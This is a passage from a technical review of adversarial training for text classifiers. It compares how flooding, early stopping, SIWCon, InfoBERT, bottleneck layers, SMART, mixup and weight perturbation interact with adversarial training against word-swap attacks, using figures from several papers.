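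Zhu and Rao argue that flooding adds no robustness by itself but does help adversarial training. In their group's 2025 study, however, Flooding-X alone raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 8.14% to 12.60% on SST-2 and from 8.8% to 12.0% on QNLI, which weakens the first claim. On SST-2, it beat FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT. The study also covers IMDB and AG News, but its figures there for ordinary BERT and PGD under TextFooler match those of Liu and colleagues to one decimal place, so they may not come from new experiments.

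### Why flooding might or might not help

Adversarial training pushes the classifier to fit every attacked text, including texts whose label is wrong or no longer fits after the attack. Often the classifier can fit these texts only by memorising them. With a flood level of 0.1, it can instead get about one text in 32 badly wrong and fit the rest. This is the best reason to expect flooding and adversarial training to complement each other.

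However, when a batch's average loss is too low, flooding applies the uphill step to every text in the batch, including those the classifier should learn. *AdaFlood* (2023) instead gives each training example its own flood level, based on the example's difficulty. Models trained this way were more robust to noise and better calibrated than those trained with other forms of flooding. An adversarial version might suit text, where only some word swaps change the meaning.

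Flooding's uphill steps may also undo some of the adversarial training. Adversarial training lowers the loss under attack partly by making the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input. When the loss under attack drops below the flood level, flooding raises it again, and one way to raise it is to increase that sensitivity.

The results for a raised training temperature give another reason to doubt that flooding helps. A high temperature seems to help by making the classifier widen its margins on texts it already gets right. Flooding stops training from widening those margins once the average loss is low enough. If wider margins make a classifier more robust to word swaps, flooding should limit that robustness.

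None of this explains why flooding helped FreeLB and harmed TAVAT. Zhu and Rao leave the question open and suggest that TAVAT's robustness to PGD may not carry over to word-level attacks. Overconfidence could also distort the comparison, because long training without a loss floor may make a classifier so confident that TextFooler can no longer rank the words properly. Flooding would then remove this false protection. Zhu and Rao don't report confidence or adjust the temperature before the attack, so this explanation remains possible.

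### Stopping earlier

If a classifier gets less robust after a certain epoch, the simplest remedy is to keep the version from that epoch. Rice and colleagues compared this with several regularisers on CIFAR-10. They held out 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the version that was most accurate on them. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly under PGD. Cutout hides part of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images.

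| Method | At the end of training | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1 | 53.3 |
| L1 penalty (sum of absolute weights) | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| Weight decay | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| Cutout | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| Mixup | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| Extra images labelled by a classifier | 52.9 | 59.8 |

The first column gives the selected version for early stopping and the final version for the other methods. No regulariser did better at the end of training than early stopping. Even at their best epochs, weight decay, cutout and mixup were within half a point of it. Only the extra images brought a clear gain, and only when combined with early stopping. Rice and colleagues also found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed much more robust.

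*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes early stopping and averaging the weights from different points in training as only partial remedies for robust overfitting. Early stopping is still the baseline that flooding needs to beat, but Zhu and Rao don't include it. Their curves show that FreeLB with flooding ends up better against PGD than FreeLB without it, but they don't give TextFooler results for FreeLB without flooding at earlier epochs.

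The PGD loss may also be a poor guide to when to stop training. In Zhu and Rao's experiments it rose from the start, so anyone who followed it would stop almost immediately. Yang and colleagues trained BERT with their single-step method for 10, 20, 30 and 40 epochs and measured accuracy under TextFooler each time. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but after 30 epochs it rose much more slowly on AG News and QNLI and fell slightly on IMDB. They attribute the fall to overfitting, because the shifts become too similar from one epoch to the next. Stopping after an epoch or two would have lost most of the robustness. These results don't contradict Zhu and Rao's, because Yang and colleagues' attack uses larger steps.

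A safer rule is to attack held-out texts with a real word-swapping attack and stop training when accuracy under that attack no longer improves. On a large dataset, this needn't add much computation. One TextFooler test on the 872 sentences takes about as much computation as 33,000 training passes. An epoch of ten-step FreeLB on the 60,600 sentences that Zhu and Rao trained on takes about 606,000 passes, so testing after every epoch would add roughly 5%. Testing a more robust classifier would take more computation, because the attack makes more queries before it succeeds or gives up.

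The number of attack steps may matter as well as the number of epochs. Zhu, Liu and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps from two to seven while keeping the total distance the same, and BERT was most robust with five or six. They suggest that too many steps may cause robust overfitting, but they don't compare the training and test losses to check this.

More varied training data may help more than a loss floor. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, researchers used a separate language model to write new prompts for each type of harmful answer, then trained a chatbot to refuse harmful requests using shifted embeddings of those prompts. Raising the number of prompts per type from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of their strongest attack from 54% to 22%. That attack used prompts generated in the same way, so some of the gain may be specific to it. The researchers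 also found that removing the loss thresholds from an existing adversarial training method improved robustness, but they don't say by how much.

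## Do regularisers on words, representations or weights help adversarial training?

Regularisers usually help adversarial training against attacks that swap or misspell words. Three studies generated new attacks against every classifier, and in all 50 of their comparisons adversarial training worked better with an added regulariser than without one. The combined gain was usually no more than the sum of the separate gains. Only mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, clearly exceeded that sum. Each result comes from a single paper by the regulariser's inventors, and the attack results for shifting the weights and inputs together come from experiments on images.

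### Evening out the influence of words

TextFooler and similar attacks replace the most important words first. In *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023) try to remove these obvious targets with SIWCon, a regulariser that trains a classifier to rely more evenly on all the words of a text.

1. Score each word by the length of the gradient of the correct class's raw score with respect to the word's embedding.
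2. Label the top 40% of words important and the bottom 40% unimportant.
3. Make two copies of the text. Copy *a* lacks some randomly chosen important words, and copy *b* lacks some unimportant ones.
4. Train the classifier to give the text and its two copies similar summary vectors, and to give other texts different ones.

The last step is contrastive learning, which pulls some pairs of vectors together and pushes others apart. If S(u, v) is the number *e* raised to the power of the cosine similarity of two summary vectors divided by a constant, the added term for a text x is

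−log { [ S(a, b) + S(x, a) + S(x, b) ] / Σ S(x, z) }

where z runs over all the texts in the batch and the copies of the other texts. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus α times this term, with α = 0.005 for BERT. The copies only lack words, so SIWCon needs no adversarial examples.

Zhan and colleagues trained all four classifiers needed to measure how adversarial training interacts with a regulariser. For adversarial training, they augmented the training set once, with attacked copies of 10% of its texts. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack, in per cent.

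| Dataset and attack | Neither | SIWCon | Augmentation | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, DeepWordBug | 9.7 | 60.3 | 68.3 | 77.3 | −41.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler | 8.3 | 30.7 | 34.7 | 40.0 | −17.0 |
| SST-2, DeepWordBug | 24.7 | 32.0 | 72.0 | 76.3 | −3.0 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.3 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| IMDB, DeepWordBug | 12.3 | 22.3 | 51.7 | 64.7 | +3.0 |
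| IMDB, TextFooler | 5.7 | 10.3 | 31.3 | 37.3 | +1.3 |

The largest negative interaction, in the first row, was unavoidable because fully additive gains would have put accuracy at 119%. On SST-2 and IMDB, the gains from SIWCon and augmentation were very nearly additive.

Zhan and colleagues also tested an LSTM and a CNN. Across all 18 results, average accuracy was 6.8% with neither method, 17.9% with SIWCon, 33.6% with augmentation and 41.1% with both. (The paper gives averages of 17.45% for SIWCon and 40.98% for both, which don't match its table.) On average, the gain from using both methods was 3.5 points less than the sum of their separate gains, or 0.3 points less without the two results for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes.

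Those two results look unusual. SST-2's sentences come from the same website as the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, yet SIWCon alone gained only about 7 points on SST-2, compared with 51 and 22 on Rotten Tomatoes. Zhan and colleagues tested SIWCon's settings using BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, so the settings may suit that case best.

Much of SIWCon's benefit seems to come from contrastive learning on texts with missing words, and evening out the importance of words may not be the main reason it works. When Zhan and colleagues deleted words at random, regardless of importance, BERT still reached 38.7% accuracy under DeepWordBug and 22.3% under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes. Random deletion therefore achieved more than half of SIWCon's gain against each attack.

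It is also unclear how much of the gain would remain against an attack that searches differently. SIWCon is meant to make the ranking of words less useful, and both attacks in the table depend on that ranking. A genetic attack such as IGA would be a better test of whether damaging swaps have become rarer or just harder to find. Zhan and colleagues deleted words and recorded the fall in confidence, which confirmed that the words had a more even influence. But overconfidence also makes those falls smaller, so this check can't rule out the false robustness that Raina and colleagues described.

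### InfoBERT's two terms

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, regularise the vectors inside the model. Their terms use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Training aims to

maximise I(Y; T) − nβ · Σ I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) + α · Σ I(Tₖ; Z)

Here Y is the label, Xᵢ is the word at position i, Tᵢ is that word's vector after the embedding layer, T is all these vectors together, n is the number of words, and Z is the summary vector. Maximising the first part amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss, so the other two parts are the regularisers.

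The first regulariser, the information bottleneck, limits how much each vector reveals about its word. This can't be applied literally, because a vector always identifies its word unless two words share it. In practice, Wang and colleagues treat each vector as the centre of a small random cloud. The penalty then depends largely on the average squared distance between word vectors, so training pulls the vectors together and a word swap changes the input less. InfoBERT does this for all words, whereas FTML did it for synonyms. A classifier could also lower the penalty by shrinking every vector and enlarging the next layer's weights. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent a similar workaround.

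The second regulariser, the anchored feature term, ties the summary vector to words that are informative but hard to attack. It ranks words by the length of the loss gradient at their embeddings. Wang and colleagues discard the words with the longest gradients as too vulnerable and those with the shortest as uninformative. For sentence pairs, they keep the words between the 50th and 90th percentiles of gradient length. In "Two woman playing poker", the chosen words include "Two", "playing" and "poker".

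Neither of InfoBERT's terms needs an adversarial example. The anchored term computes the gradient that an attack would start from but never shifts the embeddings. Without adversarial training, InfoBERT took between a third and a half less time to train than FreeLB. Liu and colleagues, and Zhu and Rao, ran InfoBERT with adversarial steps, so their figures for it measure the combined effect of its terms and adversarial training.

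Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much information about the label the vectors lose under attack. The bound falls as the mutual information between words and vectors falls, for both ordinary and attacked texts. They take this as a reason to add adversarial training, which should reduce the mutual information for attacked texts. But the bound also contains a constant that neither method reduces, so it can't show how much combining them should help.

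### What InfoBERT adds to FreeLB

Wang and colleagues trained large versions of BERT and RoBERTa and tested them on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. The figures are the percentages of test pairs classified correctly. For the last two rows, the training data included ANLI pairs.

| Model | Neither | InfoBERT's terms | FreeLB | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
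| RoBERTa | 33.2 | 36.2 | 34.4 | 36.2 | −1.2 |
| BERT | 26.5 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 | −1.4 |
| RoBERTa, with ANLI training | 53.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 58.3 | −1.5 |
| BERT, with ANLI training | 49.3 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 51.2 | +0.1 |

Adding InfoBERT's terms to FreeLB improved results in every row, but adding FreeLB to InfoBERT's terms didn't help in the first two. The same happened on a question-answering test with a misleading sentence added to each passage. RoBERTa's score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, was 72.9 with ordinary training, 76.3 with FreeLB, 78.5 with InfoBERT's terms and 78.0 with both. On these tests, the two methods partly substitute for each other.

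The paper's most impressive results are on TextFooler examples, where BERT's accuracy on altered SNLI pairs rose from 0% to 36.7% with InfoBERT's regularisation terms, 46.6% with FreeLB and 50.8% with both. But Wang and colleagues generated these pairs in advance by attacking an ordinary BERT, and testing on such examples overstates robustness.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed how large this effect can be. They used TextFooler to attack a BERT classifier trained on SST-2, which reduced its accuracy to 5.7%. Then they trained BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed. The new classifier scored 45.4% on the adversarial examples generated against the first one, but 3.5% when TextFooler attacked it directly. On IMDB, the corresponding scores were 76.6% and 1.6%. Changing the seed therefore produced a larger apparent gain than InfoBERT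 did.

InfoBERT's own results support this. On SNLI pairs altered to fool RoBERTa, BERT scored 44.9% with ordinary training and 45.4% with InfoBERT's terms, so the gain of 37 points shrank to half a point. Adding the terms to FreeLB helped somewhat more, raising its accuracy by 1.0 to 4.4 points when each model was tested on examples made to fool the other.

Wang and colleagues trained BERT with one term at a time to measure how much each contributes. The table shows accuracy on ANLI, in per cent.

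| Terms | Ordinary training | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.5 | 27.7 |
| Information bottleneck | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| Anchored features | 28.0 | 30.3 |
| Both | 29.2 | 30.9 |

With ordinary training, the bottleneck added 1.2 points, the anchored features added 1.5 and the two together added 2.7, so they contributed about equally. With FreeLB, the anchored features contributed more, and the combined gain was less than the sum of the separate gains.

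However, these figures seem to mix test and validation results. The 26.5% in the first row matches the paper's main test result, while the 29.2% and 30.9% in the last row match its validation results. On test data alone, the two terms together gained 2.2 points with ordinary training and only 0.8 with FreeLB. All of these accuracies are below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, because people wrote many of the pairs to fool BERT.

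### A bottleneck after BERT's last layer

A word's embedding is the same in every text, so a penalty on embeddings can't take account of context. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, make this objection to InfoBERT and put the bottleneck after BERT's last layer instead. Their added layer turns BERT's output into a random vector T, with 100 numbers for SST-2 and AG News and 200 for IMDB. The loss is

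L = cross-entropy + β · KL[ P(T | X) ‖ Q(T) ]

where P(T | X) is the distribution of the vector for a text X, and Q is a normal distribution that stands in for the average over all texts. If the penalty were zero, every text would have the same distribution and the classifier could learn nothing. The layer therefore keeps a detail only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than it adds to the penalty. None of this requires adversarial examples.

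Zhang and colleagues also ran all four classifiers, using FreeLB for adversarial training. They averaged results over three seeds and let each attack change at most 15% of the words. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) under TextFooler.

| Dataset | Neither | Bottleneck layer | FreeLB | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 29.5 | 40.4 | −1.4 |
| AG News | 9.1 | 68.6 | 13.6 | 70.8 | −2.3 |
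| IMDB | 0.8 | 52.2 | 38.3 | 64.3 | −25.4 |

The combination also beat the layer alone and FreeLB alone under TextBugger, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug on all three datasets. Most of the improvement came from the layer. Adding it to FreeLB gained between 8 and 57 points, while adding FreeLB to the layer gained 0.4 to 3.3 points on SST-2 and AG News and 7 to 14 on IMDB. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limit on how many words the attack could change, accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler was 5.6% with neither method, 21.1% with the layer, 8.1% with FreeLB and 23.3% with both. The gain from using both was almost exactly the sum of the separate gains.

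FreeLB looks suspiciously weak on AG News, where it scored 13.6% under TextFooler, while PGD, which trains on similar shifts, scored 59.0%. The layer would probably have added far less to PGD. Randomness may also have helped the layer. If the trained classifier still draws T at random during an attack, its confidence varies between queries, which could distort TextFooler's ranking of the words.

### Penalties that need shifted inputs

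Contrastive learning does not have to avoid adversarial examples. Pan, Hang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, take one gradient step to shift the model's whole table of word embeddings, so a word moves in the same way wherever it occurs. The classifier then trains on

L = (1 − λ)/2 · (ordinary loss + loss with shifted embeddings) + λ · contrastive term

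The contrastive term pulls together the summary vectors of a text with and without the shift, and pushes them away from those of other texts. It therefore needs the shift, unlike the contrastive term in SIWCon, which uses copies of a text with missing words. Pan and colleagues tested three of the four classifiers, but not the one with the contrastive term alone.

The experiments measured only accuracy on clean text, without attacks. Across seven language tasks, RoBERTa's average score was 88.1 with ordinary training, 88.9 with adversarial training and 89.4 with the contrastive term added. On the harder parts of three datasets of requests to chatbots, the figures were 88.1%, 88.8% and 90.1%. The term clearly improves accuracy on clean text, but these results don't show whether it improves robustness.

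SMART combines a penalty that needs shifted inputs with one that doesn't. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, add a smoothness penalty to the ordinary loss:

R = average of [ maximum over x̃ within ε of x of D(f(x̃), f(x)) ]

Here f gives the classifier's probabilities, x is the embedded text, and D is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Like virtual adversarial training, this penalty applies to any change in the prediction and needs no labels. Finding x̃ takes a gradient search, so the penalty is a form of adversarial training rather than an addition to it.

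SMART's other part keeps each update small. It adds

μ · average of D(f(x; θ), f(x; θ̃))

where θ̃ is a running average of earlier weights. This penalises the classifier for changing its predictions on unaltered texts too quickly, and so it is an example-free regulariser. To measure the interaction between the two parts, one would have to attack classifiers trained with each part alone.

Jiang and colleagues designed SMART to improve accuracy on new text. It changes each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001, so the shift of a 20-token text in a standard BERT has a length of at most about 0.0012. FreeLB's limit on SST-2 is about 500 times larger. SMART raised BERT's clean accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small sentence-pair dataset, but only from 92.9% to 93.0% on SST-2.

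In the bottleneck-layer paper's experiments, SMART's accuracy under TextFooler was 32.8% on SST-2, compared with 25.3% for ordinary BERT, and 48.2% on IMDB, compared with 0.8%. Under BERT-Attack on SST-2, SMART was only 0.1 points more accurate than ordinary BERT. The experiments didn't test SMART's two parts separately, so it is unclear whether the part that uses no adversarial examples contributed.

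### Blending training examples

Mixup trains a classifier on blends of two examples and their labels:

x̂ = λ · xᵢ + (1 − λ) · xⱼ, ŷ = λ · yᵢ + (1 − λ) · yⱼ

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7 and the first text is positive and the second negative, the target is 70% positive. Words can't be blended, so Si and colleagues blend the vectors inside BERT, at layer 7, 9 or 12. One version blends the vectors of all the tokens, and the other blends only the summary vectors.

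Mixup alone needs no adversarial examples. Si and colleagues combine it with one-off augmentation by adding attacked texts to the training set and then blending any two texts from the enlarged set. The loss is the cross-entropy on the unblended texts plus the KL divergence between predictions and targets on the blends. They generated new attacks against each classifier. The table shows percentage accuracy under TextFooler for the version that blends summary vectors.

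| Model and dataset | Neither | Mixup | Augmentation | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 17.4 | +6.7 |
| BERT, IMDB | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 17.4 | +13.3 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 16.8 | +4.3 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 6.4 | 22.3 | 12.5 | 49.2 | +20.7 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 25.5 | 22.6 | 44.6 | 51.3 | +9.6 |

Combining mixup with adversarial augmentation usually improved robustness by more than the sum of their separate gains. This was true in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered both versions of mixup and both attacks, TextFooler and PWWS. Across all 20, the combined gain exceeded the sum by an average of 9.5 points. The combination also avoided most of the small loss of clean accuracy that augmentation alone caused.

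This may be because augmentation supplies only a few altered texts, while mixup turns them into many more training points. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) notes that blending a text with its own altered version amounts to training on adversarial examples only when λ is at one extreme, and to ordinary training when it is at the other. Values in between cover the line from the original to the altered text, much as ASCC and DNE cover the space between synonyms.

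In theory, however, adversarial training could help less when mixup is already in use. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) describes an explanation of mixup's robustness in which its loss approximates an upper bound on the loss under attack. Mixup would then already lower the loss that adversarial training targets. But this explanation concerns attacks that limit the length of a shift, and word swaps often exceed that limit.

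Individual figures in this study are not very reliable. Si and colleagues trained an ordinary RoBERTa on IMDB with three seeds, and its accuracy under the PWWS attack was 16.0%, 27.5% and 17.2%. Changing the seed alone could easily shift an interaction by more than ten points. The consistency of the results across datasets is more convincing than any single figure, although many of the comparisons share the same baselines.

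The combined method may also have done better partly because it had more settings to tune than either part alone. Si and colleagues searched over both the number of adversarial examples and the setting that controls λ. They also trained on examples from the same attack that they used in each test, so we don't know whether the extra gain carries over to other attacks.

### Shifting the weights as well as the inputs

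Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, joins adversarial training with the idea behind sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). It aims to

minimise over θ: maximum over v of { average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ] }

where the input shift δ and the weight shift v are again limited in size. The weights should then lie in a region where the attacked loss stays low all around. The weight shift doesn't itself require adversarial examples, since SAM computes one from the ordinary loss, but AWP computes it from the attacked loss.

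Zhang and colleagues tested AWP on CIFAR-10 images when they compared SAM with adversarial training. The attack could change an image by a total length of up to 32/255, and the two adversarial methods trained on changes up to four times as long.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 31.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial | 89.2 | 84.8 |
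| AWP | 89.7 | 86.3 |

Shifting the weights raised accuracy under attack by 20 points by itself but by only 1.5 on top of adversarial training. The interaction is therefore about −19 points, if we treat SAM as AWP without the attack. However, the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under attack was already within 4.4 points of its clean accuracy, so a stronger attack would have left more room for AWP to help. When the adversarial methods limited the change to each pixel instead, AWP raised accuracy under attack by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5.

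The same researchers trained text classifiers with SAM and with adversarial examples, but not with both together. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to a combined test, although it involves no attacks. It improves SAM's weight shift by giving more influence to texts whose gradients change quickly. This approximates a separate shift for each text, which would take about seven times as much compute. The method raised RoBERTa's average score on eight language tasks from 88.9 to 90.1, compared with 89.6 for ordinary SAM and 89.8 for FreeLB.

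In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, combining SAM with random noise in the embeddings. The average score was 74.9 with neither, 75.3 with noise, 75.5 with SAM and 76.4 with both, an interaction of +0.5. With RoBERTa, the interaction was +0.4. Shifting inputs and weights together may therefore help on text. However, random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, and a better similarity score doesn't mean a classifier is harder to fool.

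### Which pairings have a fair test?

Four pairings have results for all four classifiers. The next table shows their accuracies in per cent, averaged over each study's datasets, models and attacks. The InfoBERT averages use the ANLI test results, and those for the bottleneck layer use the attacks limited to 15% of the words. The interactions are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Pairing | Neither | Regulariser | Adversarial training | Both | Interaction |
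|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIWCon and augmentation | 6.8 | 17.9 | 33.6 | 41.1 | −3.5 |
| InfoBERT's terms and FreeLB | 40.7 | 43.1 | 42.1 | 43.5 | −1.0 |
| Bottleneck layer and FreeLB | 20.1 | 54.1 | 33.9 | 59.2 | −8.7 |
| Mixup of summary vectors and augmentation | 18.5 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 41.1 | +11.4 |
| Mixup of all tokens and augmentation | 18.5 | 24.6 | 24.9 | 38.6 | +7.6 |

SIWCon and the bottleneck layer have the fairest tests, which used new attacks for each classifier and averaged the results over several seeds. Mixup's test also used new attacks, but its results need repeating with more seeds. InfoBERT has the weakest test because it used the same test examples for every classifier.

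All four studies appeared before Raina and colleagues proposed correcting the temperature in 2024, so some of the gains may be false robustness. Mixup is probably the least prone to extreme overconfidence, because its blended labels discourage very confident predictions. Results for SIWCon and mixup also come only from one-off augmentation. These regularisers might help less with A2T, because its adversarial examples are fresher.
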